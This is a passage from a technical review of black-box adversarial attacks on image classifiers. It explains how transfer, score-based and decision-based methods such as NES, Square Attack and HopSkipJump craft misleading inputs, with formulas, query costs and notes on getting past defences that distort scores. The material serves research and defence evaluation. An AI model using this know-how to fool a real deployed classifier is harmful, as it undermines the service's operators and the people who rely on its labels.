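# How well defences hold against transfer, decision-based and score-based black-box attacks

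## What a black-box attacker can see and what each attack requires

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gives it a wrong label, even though a person would notice nothing odd. In its survey of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists attacks on spam filters in 2004 among the early cases and dates the first effective methods against neural networks to 2013.

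A white-box attacker, who has the network's parameters, can find such a picture fairly easily by computing the gradient, which gives how much, and in which direction, changing each pixel moves the output. A company that offers its classifier over the internet normally keeps the parameters private, so a black-box attacker has to work without them. They can submit pictures and read the confidence scores, submit pictures and read only the labels, or fool another model and hope that the same picture fools the target too.

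A defence can stop one type of black-box attack and leave the others unaffected. For example, a defence that changes the returned scores but keeps the label can look strong when tested with score-based attacks, yet may do nothing to hinder an attack that doesn't use scores.

Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories, and real attackers can use much cruder methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these examples with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

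### From picture to label

For each picture $x$ the network computes one raw number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts a model's logits into confidence scores, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. This class also has the highest logit, because softmax keeps the order.

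Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, gives a picture of a cat the logits 6, 4 and 1. An attacker changes the picture a little, then a little more. The logits in the second and third rows are invented for illustration.

| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Confidence scores | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 4, 1 | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | 2 | cat |
| Small change | 5.5, 4.3, 1 | 0.762, 0.230, 0.008 | 1.2 | cat |
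| Larger change | 4.9, 5.0, 1 | 0.470, 0.520, 0.010 | −0.1 | dog |

The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The label is wrong once the margin falls below zero, and *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) uses this as its test of a successful attack. An attacker who receives scores instead of logits can work out the margin, because the difference between the natural logarithms of two scores equals the difference between their logits. For the original picture, ln 0.876 − ln 0.118 is about 2. Some papers subtract the probabilities directly, which gives a different value, here 0.757, but always the same sign.

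Each picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value (150,528 of them for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels). The decision boundary between cat and dog is the set of points where the predicted label changes from one to the other. The attacker starts from a point on the cat side and wants to find a nearby point on the dog side.

The size of the change must be limited, since otherwise the attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, so an adversarial example $x'$ made from an image $x$ must satisfy $\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$. The norm determines how the change is measured. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the biggest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squares of all changes, and $\ell_0$ is the number of values changed. *Mitigating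 Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) sets the budget for its $\ell_\infty$ tests at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

The attacker also has a query budget, the number of inputs they may submit to the target. Javeri and colleagues allow 1,000 per picture. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, lists rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion as reasons for a limit. It also mentions a case with no limit, where the attacker has the model on their own hardware but a secure enclave keeps it encrypted.

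### What each attack needs

A score-based attack needs only the confidence scores that the target returns when queried. The attacker tries a change, checks whether the margin shrank, and continues from there. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of recent black-box attacks, treats this as an improvement on the transfer approach because the attacker needs no knowledge of the dataset. Javeri and colleagues tested a random-search method named Square Attack against an undefended ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They found that it succeeded on 99.47% of pictures and needed only about 134 queries per success.

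A decision-based attack also queries the target but uses only the predicted label. In the table above, the label is still "cat" after the small change, so the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped. Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, which *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives as the main reason these attacks are hard.

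How many more queries decision-based attacks need is less settled. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) contrasts dozens of queries for strong score-based attacks with thousands for decision-based ones, and Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, give a figure of up to tens of thousands. The number depends heavily on the method. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, ran several label-only attacks on ImageNet images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03. RayS, which is built for that norm, succeeded on 67.6% of them within 1,000 queries and 93.4% within 5,000. Sign-OPT succeeded on 7.8% within 5,000. The network and the perturbation budget differ from those in the Square Attack test, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable, but a good label-only attack is clearly feasible.

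A transfer attack makes adversarial examples on a surrogate model, which the attacker fully controls, and submits them to the target. It works to the extent that models for the same task share weaknesses. The attacker needs a surrogate, which can be downloaded or trained on data resembling the target's. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) assumes that the training data is available.

Suya and colleagues sort attacks by how much the attacker's data overlaps with the target's, and they found that most transfer research assumes complete overlap. They think an attacker is more likely to have plenty of data that is only somewhat similar to the target's, but they found almost no work on that case. Published transfer results may therefore overstate how well these attacks would work in practice.

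A transfer attacker may need no output from the target before the final submission. In an example from Suya and colleagues, someone writing malware to evade a victim's scanner may have no way to query that scanner beforehand. Other transfer attackers can query the target. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) distinguishes "pure" attackers, who have training data but no query access, from adaptive attackers, who have both.

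An attacker who gets no feedback from the target model can't be sure that an adversarial example will fool it. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) built adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, about 0.063. Examples made with MI-FGSM, a common baseline, fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 57.9% of the time, but fooled a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, only 14.5% of the time. GRA, a stronger method, raised these rates to 84.6% and 46.3%.

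| Attack | Queries before the final submission | Output needed | Knowledge of the task | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | Many, each building on earlier answers | Confidence scores or logits | None beyond the picture and its label | Dozens to hundreds of queries per picture |
| Decision-based | Many, each building on earlier answers | Predicted label | None for an arbitrary error; usually a picture of the desired class for a chosen one | Hundreds to tens of thousands of queries per picture |
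| Transfer | None required | None required | A surrogate for the same or a similar task, or data to train one | Computing time on the attacker's side; success varies with the target |

Real attackers can mix these resources. In *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), the best score-based and the best decision-based methods both used a surrogate to guide their queries. Suya and colleagues tried a simpler approach with four surrogates. They first submitted transferred examples, then ran Square Attack on the pictures whose examples had failed to transfer. Success stayed at 100%, and the average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117.

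### Scores contain the label

Anyone who receives the scores 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006 also knows that the label is "cat", because that class has the highest score. An attacker with scores can therefore run any decision-based attack using only the label, and so can do at least as well as the best label-only attack within the same query budget. An attacker who sees only the label "cat" cannot calculate the margin, because that label fits both the first and second rows of the example.

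Many real services return scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues tested targeted attacks that received only the top class's score. With 100,000 queries allowed, a label-only attack that ignored the score did better most of the time than a version of Square Attack adapted to use it. Ignoring the scores is therefore sometimes sensible even when nobody has tampered with them. The full list of scores gives a large advantage, though. Suya and colleagues put the success of the best label-only attack at 20% within 10,000 queries, against nearly 100% for attacks with all the scores.

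### What counts as success

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one label that the attacker chose in advance. In the example, an untargeted attacker has to close a gap of 2 between cat and dog. An attacker who wants "truck" has to close a gap of 5 and also keep "dog" from becoming the top label instead.

Targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen class, can be far harder than untargeted ones, which only need to cause an error. Yuan and colleagues report that their own label-only attack, GuidedRay, succeeded on 93.9% of ImageNet pictures within 5,000 queries when untargeted. The targeted version reached 40.2%, even with a perturbation budget of 0.2 instead of 0.03, and needed a sample picture of the chosen class to start from. With 30 sample pictures, the rate rose to 77.4%, so knowledge of the task can make up for a lot of missing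 feedback. Targeted transfer attacks also take more computation: Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks for 10 steps on the surrogate and targeted ones for 300.

Two measures of the outcome are in common use, and it is easy to mix them up. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors within its budgets. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the classifier still gets right afterwards. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and an untargeted attack turns 600 of those into errors. The attack success rate is 600/800, or 75%. Accuracy under attack is 200/1,000, or 20%. In general

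$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{ordinary accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}),$$

provided that pictures the classifier already got wrong stay wrong. Definitions also drift between papers. The formula in Wang and colleagues counts every wrong label among the submitted adversarial examples, which includes mistakes the target would have made anyway unless somebody removes those pictures first.

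Papers usually average query counts over successful attacks only, which can make an attack that often fails look efficient. In targeted tests by Yuan and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, RayS averaged 1,664 queries and succeeded on 38.9% of the pictures, while a rival attack named Bounce averaged 2,568 queries and succeeded on 69.5%.

### Where a defender can intervene

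The defender has far more access than any of these attackers. Lee and colleagues assume a defender who controls the model and sees its complete outputs and every incoming query. The defender can act in four places: on the input before it reaches the network, on the classifier through its training or internal structure, on the scores or label returned to the user, and on the log of earlier queries.

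Every adversarial example passes through the input stage and the classifier, but the returned output matters only if the attacker uses it. A decision-based attack may leave thousands of nearly identical images in the query log, while a transfer attack may leave only the finished adversarial example.

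## How score-based attacks use confidence values

A query to an undefended classifier gives a score-based attacker the margin at one more point. An untargeted attacker who works with probabilities tries to reduce

$$f(x) = p_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x),$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The same difference in logits serves equally well. A targeted attacker reduces the gap between the chosen class and its strongest rival instead.

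The scores give the value of this function at a point but not its slope, so the attacker still has to find out which pixel values to raise and which to lower. The attacker can estimate the slope from many nearby queries, or try random changes and keep the ones that help.

### Estimating the gradient

The obvious way to estimate a gradient is to change one pixel value at a time and measure how much the margin changes. For a picture with 150,528 pixel values, a single gradient would take 150,529 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) estimated that earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers took on the order of millions of queries. They proposed changing all the pixels at once, in random directions, with a method called Natural Evolution Strategies (NES).

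Let $u$ be a random direction whose entries come from a standard normal distribution, and let $\mu$ be a small number. If the attacker moves the picture by $\mu u$, the margin changes by roughly $\mu$ times the slope in that direction. Dividing by $\mu$ gives the slope, and multiplying by $u$ turns it back into a direction. The average over $m$ random directions is the finite-difference estimate:

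$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

Directions that raise the margin enter the sum with a plus sign, and directions that lower it enter reversed. With enough samples the irrelevant parts cancel and the true gradient remains. NES uses pairs of opposite points:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{2n\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x - \mu u_i)\big]\, u_i$$

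This costs $2n$ queries for $n$ directions, but it makes the estimate less noisy. The attacker then takes a step that lowers the margin:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t - \eta \,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_t)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the sign function reduces each entry of the estimate to plus or minus one. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings the image back inside the perturbation budget. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, a pixel value that started at 0.40 has to stay between 0.35 and 0.45, so if a step takes it to 0.453, the projection moves it back to 0.45.

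The NES gradient estimate is poor. With $m$ samples in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is about $\sqrt{m/(m+d)}$. For 60 samples and 150,528 pixel values, that is 0.02, or an angle of almost 89 degrees. The attack still works because a direction slightly on the correct side of perpendicular lowers the margin a little, and the attacker can repeat the step. NES uses so many queries because its estimates are this inaccurate.

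Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 0.05. They succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. One image-moderation service at the time charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so the median attack would have cost about $22.

"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" also adapts NES to a classifier that returns only the top class and its score. The attacker starts from a picture of the target class, so that class is already on top, then alternates between blending in the original picture and raising the target's score. The attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. A version of it worked against Google's Cloud Vision service, whose scores did not add up to one. The score doesn't have to be a probability, as long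 as it rises and falls with how strongly the classifier predicts the class.

### Using what the attacker already knows about the gradient

NES estimates the gradient from scratch at each step. *Prior Convictions* (2018) proves that a standard least-squares estimator, which covers the best methods of the time, is in a certain sense optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. To do better, the attacker needs outside information, and the paper identifies two sources: the gradient resembles the one from the previous step, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

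The Bandits attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it with each new pair of queries. It also estimates the gradient at a lower resolution than the image. If all the values in a 4-by-4 block of one colour channel shared a single gradient entry, the attacker would have 9,408 unknowns instead of 150,528, and 60 samples would give an estimate with a cosine similarity to the true gradient of about 0.08 instead of 0.02. Real gradients vary within each block, so the actual gain is smaller. *Prior Convictions* reports a two- to sixfold improvement in success rate and query efficiency.

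SignHunter looks only for the sign of each gradient entry $g_i$. For small changes $\delta$, the margin moves by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, this sum is lowest when every pixel value moves by the full amount, $\delta_i = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, so the attacker needs only a plus or a minus for each value. SignHunter starts with one pattern of signs and flips it over the whole picture, then over halves, quarters and smaller pieces, keeping each flip that lowers the margin. Benchmarks usually list it under gradient estimation, although the attacker is testing whether each change helps rather than measuring a slope.

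### Keeping or rejecting a random change

Random search consists entirely of such checks. The attacker draws a change $u_t$, adds it to the current picture and computes the difference

$$h_t = f(x_t + \mu u_t) - f(x_t).$$

The rule for the next picture is

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t + \mu u_t & \text{if } h_t < 0 \\ x_t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with the candidate first brought inside the perturbation budget if necessary.

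Suppose the current picture of a cat has logits of 7.1 for cat and 4.0 for dog, a margin of 3.1. The attacker changes a patch of pixels and the logits become 6.9 and 4.1, a margin of 2.8. Because the margin fell by 0.3, the attacker keeps the change and makes the next one on top of it. If the other classes are negligible, the confidence in "cat" has dropped only from 0.957 to 0.943, but that is enough for the attacker to see that the change helped.

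The attacker would have made the same decision if the classifier had returned margins of 31 and 28, or 3.1 and 3.09, because the rule uses only the sign of the difference. If the classifier had returned 3.1 and 3.2, the attacker would have discarded a useful change. The attacker also stores the current picture's margin, so testing each candidate takes one query.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA), one of the simplest score-based attacks. It uses a fixed set of perpendicular directions, each of length one. These can be single pixel values or smooth wave patterns spread over the picture. The attacker picks a direction at random and tries adding a small step along it to the picture. If that doesn't lower the score of the correct class, they try subtracting the step.

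Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared lengths of the steps add up, by Pythagoras's theorem. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the resulting limit after $T$ steps of size $s$ as $\|\delta_T\|_2^2 \le T s^2$. With steps of 0.2, an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 allows 625 accepted changes. The perturbation grows slowly and predictably, but each step has little effect.

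### Why Square Attack needs so few queries

Square Attack uses the same accept-or-reject rule with much better candidates, each of which recolours a square patch at a random position. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the method, describes updates that keep the whole perturbation at about the maximum size.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the Square attacker moves every value in the patch up or down by the full $\epsilon$, to one edge of its allowed range. As with SignHunter, the reason is that the best perturbation lies at the edges if the margin is roughly linear over such small changes. This also saves queries, because the values are at the edge from the first query. In the *Random Logit Scaling* tests, by contrast, NES took steps of 0.005 on ImageNet under a budget of 0.05, so a pixel value needed ten steps in the same direction to reach the edge. With 60 samples per gradient, that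 took at least 600 queries.

The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose filters process small patches of neighbouring pixels. A uniform square shifts a filter's output in the same direction at many positions, while scattered changes of random sign partly cancel out within the filter. In the original experiments, which varied the design one part at a time, the average number of queries fell from 401 with scattered random changes to 73 with the full method.

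The squares also shrink on a fixed schedule. They usually start at 5% of the picture's area, which is about 50 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. In the standard version for 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50 and 200 steps, giving widths of about 35, 25 and 18 pixels, and it halves further later on. Large squares make big gains early, when almost any strong disturbance helps. Later, they would overwrite too many changes that already work, so the attacker switches to smaller corrections.

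*Square Attack* also claims that gradient masking does not affect its method. Gradient masking hides the information an attack follows without removing the adversarial examples. A classifier whose scores are flat or jagged over tiny distances can ruin an NES estimate, but Square Attack's full-size changes jump over such local features. This immunity covers only that type of masking, because the attack still compares two returned scores and false scores can mislead it.

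### Query counts on undefended models

*Random Logit Scaling* contains one of the more useful recent comparisons because it tests all the attacks on the same networks under the same limits. The attacks are untargeted and run on 1,000 pictures from each dataset, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per picture. ResNet-18 is a smaller version of ResNet-50, and ZO-signSGD is another attack that follows the sign of an estimated gradient.

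| Attack | ImageNet, ResNet-50: success, average queries | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: success, average queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | 79.18%, 1,615 | 94.56%, 371 |
| NES | 99.34%, 1,406 | 99.48%, 347 |
| Bandits | 99.6%, 428 | 100%, 213 |
| SignHunter | 100%, 314 | 100%, 213 |
| Square | 100%, 74 | 100%, 115 |

Square needs the fewest queries on average on both datasets, and on ImageNet it needs about a nineteenth as many as NES. The averages cover only successful attacks, but this makes little difference except for ZO-signSGD, because nearly all attacks by the other methods succeed.

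CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 pixel values, and NES needs about a quarter as many queries on them as on ImageNet images. Square needs slightly more queries on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. This fits the idea that gradient estimation needs more queries when images have more pixels, while changing large squares avoids this increase, although the networks and the number of classes also differ between the datasets.

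Javeri and colleagues needed an average of about 134 queries, compared with 74 here, under the same perturbation budget. Their lower cap of 1,000 queries should have reduced the average by removing the longest successful attacks, so the gap must come from something else, perhaps the sample of pictures or the exact network weights. The cap had the expected effect on Bandits, for which they found 87.05% success at an average of 252 queries, compared with 99.6% and 428 in the table.

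The norm affects query counts even more. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, *Random Logit Scaling* reports 830 queries and 97.83% success for Square, and 961 queries and 98.76% success for Bandits. "Dozens of queries" fairly describes Square under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, but not score-based attacks in general.

ResNet-50 is also a fairly easy target. Zheng and colleagues compared five architectures and found that attackers generally needed more queries per unit of success against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, than against ResNet-50 or the older VGG-19. In the study's visualisations, the harder networks had smoother, less fragmented decision boundaries. Within one network, the number of queries needed varies a lot between images, and those that need the most tend to lie far from the boundary. But Javeri and colleagues still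 got 97.90% success against ViT-B/16 with Square in at most 1,000 queries.

### Stronger attacks

A 2025 journal benchmark by Zheng and colleagues agrees with these figures, ranking Square first among random-search methods and SignHunter first among gradient-estimation methods. The ranking held when they repeated the tests on five different samples of ImageNet images. Two surrogate-guided attacks did better overall, with MCG first and PRGF close behind.

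It is less clear whether combining a surrogate with queries always helps. *TransferBench*, a benchmark of attacks that combine several surrogates, covers 17 settings and finds that refining these attacks with queries brings little or no benefit. The two results can both be right because they use different baselines. *TransferBench* compares against a transfer attack that makes no queries, while MCG and PRGF beat query attacks that have no surrogate. Still, an attacker with good surrogates may need the target's scores less than the ranking suggests.

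Among attacks that use scores alone, Square is still the standard choice for testing defences. The defence papers of 2026 still test mainly against Square, Bandits and SignHunter, all published by 2020. The newest attack in the tests by Javeri and colleagues and in *Random Logit Scaling* is BruSLeAttack from 2024, which changes only a small number of pixels (an $\ell_0$ budget). On an undefended ResNet-18, it succeeded on 79.78% of CIFAR-10 images within 1,000 queries. Square already has a 100% success rate on standard networks, so a new $\ell_\infty$ attack could improve on it only by using fewer queries or by working better against defences.

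### What a defender could corrupt

Both families of attack work by comparing the scores the model returns. Fu and colleagues write them as a single loop in which the attacker generates a candidate, which may take several queries, and keeps it if the margin is lower. A defender who controls the scores can change the sign or size of the difference between two scores, or make that difference vary when the queries are repeated.

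Errors in the sign of a score change harm the attack most. A random-search attacker who sees the wrong sign keeps a harmful change or discards a useful one, and an NES attacker adds a direction to the gradient estimate with the wrong sign. Javeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often this happens. If the gradient implied by the returned scores makes an angle $\theta$ with the true gradient, a small random step gets the wrong sign with probability of about $\theta/\pi$. At 50 degrees, the sign is wrong about 28% of the time. At 90 degrees, it is wrong half the time and carries no information. A full reversal would be worse for the defender than 90 degrees, since an attacker who noticed it could reverse every sign.

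Score-based attacks can work without knowing the size of the differences in confidence between queries. Random search ignores size, and gradient estimation can do without it because averaging the random directions using only the sign of each difference still gives a result that points along the gradient on average. Uneven distortion of the differences does hurt, because in an NES estimate made from 60 differences, one hugely inflated difference can outweigh the other 59.

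Large margins can also hide the sign of the difference through rounding. If the margins of 3.1 and 2.8 grow tenfold, to 31 and 28, the confidence in "cat" is so close to one that 32-bit floating-point numbers store it as exactly 1 in both cases. An attacker who subtracts these probabilities gets zero, but one who takes logarithms can still recover the difference from the tiny score for "dog", unless the service rounds that score to zero.

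Repeatability matters because the attacker compares scores from separate queries. If the same picture can return 2.6 one time and 3.4 another, a fall from 3.1 to 2.8 may be the effect of the attacker's change or just noise. In random search, the attacker stores the lowest score so far as the value to beat, so one falsely low reading can make it reject real improvements later. Gradient estimation magnifies noise because it divides by a small $\mu$. With $\mu = 0.001$, an error of 0.01 in the margin becomes an error of 10 in the estimated slope. The attacker can reduce the noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers, but this uses up the query budget faster.

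## How decision-based attacks work from labels alone

Close to the original picture, the label is the same in all directions, so the attacker can't tell which way to move. Most decision-based attacks therefore start on the other side of the decision boundary, with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, however different it looks. The attacker moves this picture towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. For untargeted attacks, *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) starts by mixing more and more random noise into the original until the label changes. For targeted attacks, it starts from a picture of the chosen class.

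The attacker then has a misclassified image at every step, and the attack succeeds once that image is within the perturbation budget of the original.

### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first decision-based attack that worked on ImageNet networks. In each round of this Boundary Attack, the attacker moves the current picture slightly in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original the same. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a short step towards the original and keeps the new picture if its label is wrong too.

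The attacker adjusts the step sizes during the attack. If the boundary is roughly flat over the length of a sideways move, about half of those moves should leave the picture misclassified. A much lower share means that the boundary curves away within that length, so the attacker shortens the move. The steps towards the original must also shrink as the picture gets closer to it, and the attack ends when they are close to zero.

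This walk wastes a lot of information, because a rejected move uses a query but has no effect on the next move. Brendel and colleagues found that the attack took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge against a ResNet-50. It produced useful pictures much earlier. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, the picture looked like a tiger cat to people but the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

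The final perturbations were nearly as small as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, which uses the true gradient. An attacker who can make enough queries can therefore find a very close adversarial example from labels alone.

### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump uses information from every query, including those that return the correct label. It repeatedly searches for the decision boundary, estimates the gradient there, and takes a step.

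The attacker finds the boundary by binary search. They blend the original and the misclassified picture half and half and query the result. If the label is wrong, the boundary lies between the blend and the original; otherwise, it lies between the blend and the misclassified picture. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten narrow it by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If the two pictures are 40 apart in the $\ell_2$ norm, ten queries place the boundary to within about 0.04. HopSkipJump searches more finely, and its stopping rule for $\ell_2$ attacks works out at 26 queries for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

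From the boundary point $x_t$, the attacker tests $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length one, moving a tiny distance $\delta$ along each. They record $\phi_b = +1$ if the label at $x_t + \delta u_b$ is wrong and $\phi_b = -1$ if it is right. The gradient estimate is

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (\phi_b - \bar\phi)\, u_b,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the $\phi_b$. Directions that lead into the wrong region enter with a plus sign and the others enter reversed, so the sum points roughly the way the margin falls fastest.

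Subtracting the average matters because binary search stops slightly on the misclassified side of the boundary. Suppose 95 of 100 test points get a wrong label. These 95 answers contain little information, but they would dominate the sum without the correction. Subtracting the average gives each of them a weight of 0.1 and each of the five rare answers a weight of −1.9.

The attacker then steps along $\hat v$, deeper into the wrong region. The step size starts at the current distance from the original divided by $\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the round number, and the attacker halves it until the label is wrong. The step can temporarily move the picture further from the original, but the next binary search starts from a better position and usually finds a boundary point closer to the original. The number of test directions starts at 100 and grows with $\sqrt t$.

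Having only a plus or minus for each direction costs surprisingly little accuracy. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* gives the expected squared cosine between the true gradient and an estimate made from the signs in $q$ perpendicular directions:

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1) + 1\right)$$

For 100 directions and 150,528 pixel values, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.021. Exact slopes in the same 100 directions would give 0.026, so the label-only attacker's cosine is about a fifth lower. A bigger handicap is that the label-only estimate works only at the boundary, so the attacker must repeatedly spend queries on searches to get back there. An attacker with scores can measure the slope anywhere, including right next to the original.

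Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks against a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images. The table gives the median $\ell_2$ distance from the original image after a fixed number of queries.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
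| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

### Searching for the closest boundary by direction

Other attacks search over directions from the original picture $x$. For a given direction $\theta$, the attacker measures the distance $g(\theta)$ from $x$ to the decision boundary. The best perturbation lies in the direction where $g$ is smallest.

Each value of $g$ takes a binary search of tens of queries, which made the earliest attack of this type, Opt, very expensive. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, noticed that a single query shows whether a new direction is better. Suppose the boundary is 8 away in the current direction. The attacker turns slightly and queries the picture at a distance of 8 in the new direction. If its label is wrong, the boundary there must be closer than 8. For a random turn $u$ and a small number $\tau$,

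$$\mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta + \tau u) - g(\theta)\big) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the label at } x + g(\theta)\,\frac{\theta + \tau u}{\|\theta + \tau u\|} \text{ is wrong} \\ +1 & \text{if it is right.}\end{cases}$$

Sign-OPT multiplies each random turn by its sign, adds the results and turns $\theta$ in the opposite direction. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, it needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks, which typically used more than 20,000 per picture.

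Two recent attacks build on this method. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* adds momentum, so the attacker estimates the gradient at a point slightly ahead in the direction of earlier updates. It reports better query efficiency than 13 other attacks in minimising the $\ell_2$ distance. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds the gradient of a surrogate model to the random directions.

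For $\ell_\infty$ budgets, *RayS* (Chen, 2020) drops the gradient estimate. As in SignHunter, every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, and the attacker flips the signs of halves, quarters and smaller blocks of the picture. The attacker starts with a plus for every value. Because labels don't show the margin, the attacker keeps each flip that brings the decision boundary closer.

*ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two perturbations without finding exactly where either one crosses the decision boundary. The attacker shrinks both together until only one still causes an error.

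Geometric attacks use the shape of the boundary instead. In *CGBA* (2023), the attacker searches along a semicircle between the current boundary point and the original, tilted in the direction of an estimated gradient. The path starts on the misclassified side and ends at the original, so it must cross the boundary. A binary search over the angle finds a crossing. Every point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the starting point is. If the starting distance is $r$, a crossing at an angle $\alpha$ is $r\cos\alpha$ from the original, so a crossing at 60 degrees halves the perturbation.

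### Rebuilding a score from labels

An attacker can also turn labels into a rough score and then run a score-based attack. Ilyas and colleagues added small random noise to many copies of a picture and used the share that got the target label as the score. Close to the boundary, noise pushes some copies across it, so the share rises as the picture moves further into the target region. The share depends only on labels, so changing the scores the model returns does not affect it.

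Suppose the attacker makes 50 noisy copies and 31 of them keep the target label. The rebuilt score is 31/50 = 0.62, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{50}} \approx 0.07.$$

An improvement from 0.62 to 0.65, for example, would be too small to detect reliably in that noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 2,360 copies. The attacker also needs a rebuilt score at many points to estimate one gradient. Using 50 copies at each of 50 points would take 2,500 queries.

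Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on the same network with the same perturbation budget as before, and succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures. The median attack took 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as with full scores. At the moderation service's price, it would have cost about $6,500 instead of $22. Labels can therefore replace scores, but later attacks need far fewer queries because they search for the boundary directly.

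### Untargeted attacks in 2026

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, the most efficient untargeted attack in recent tests, which builds on the ideas of RayS and ADBA. One of its two changes is the starting direction. RayS starts with a plus for every pixel value, but DPAttack starts with a pattern of plus and minus patches generated from the picture's mix of coarse and fine detail. The median distance to the boundary in this direction was 0.069, compared with 0.533 for RayS. On many pictures, the attacker is therefore almost within a budget of 0.05 before the search begins.

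DPAttack also flips whole patches of equal sign. Fixed halves and quarters would cut across these patches, and gains in one part of a block could cancel losses in another. On ImageNet, using patches leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units to search instead of 150,528 pixel values.

The table shows the success rates that Liu and colleagues measured against a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. TtBA, a 2025 attack, estimates the gradient at the boundary, as HopSkipJump does.

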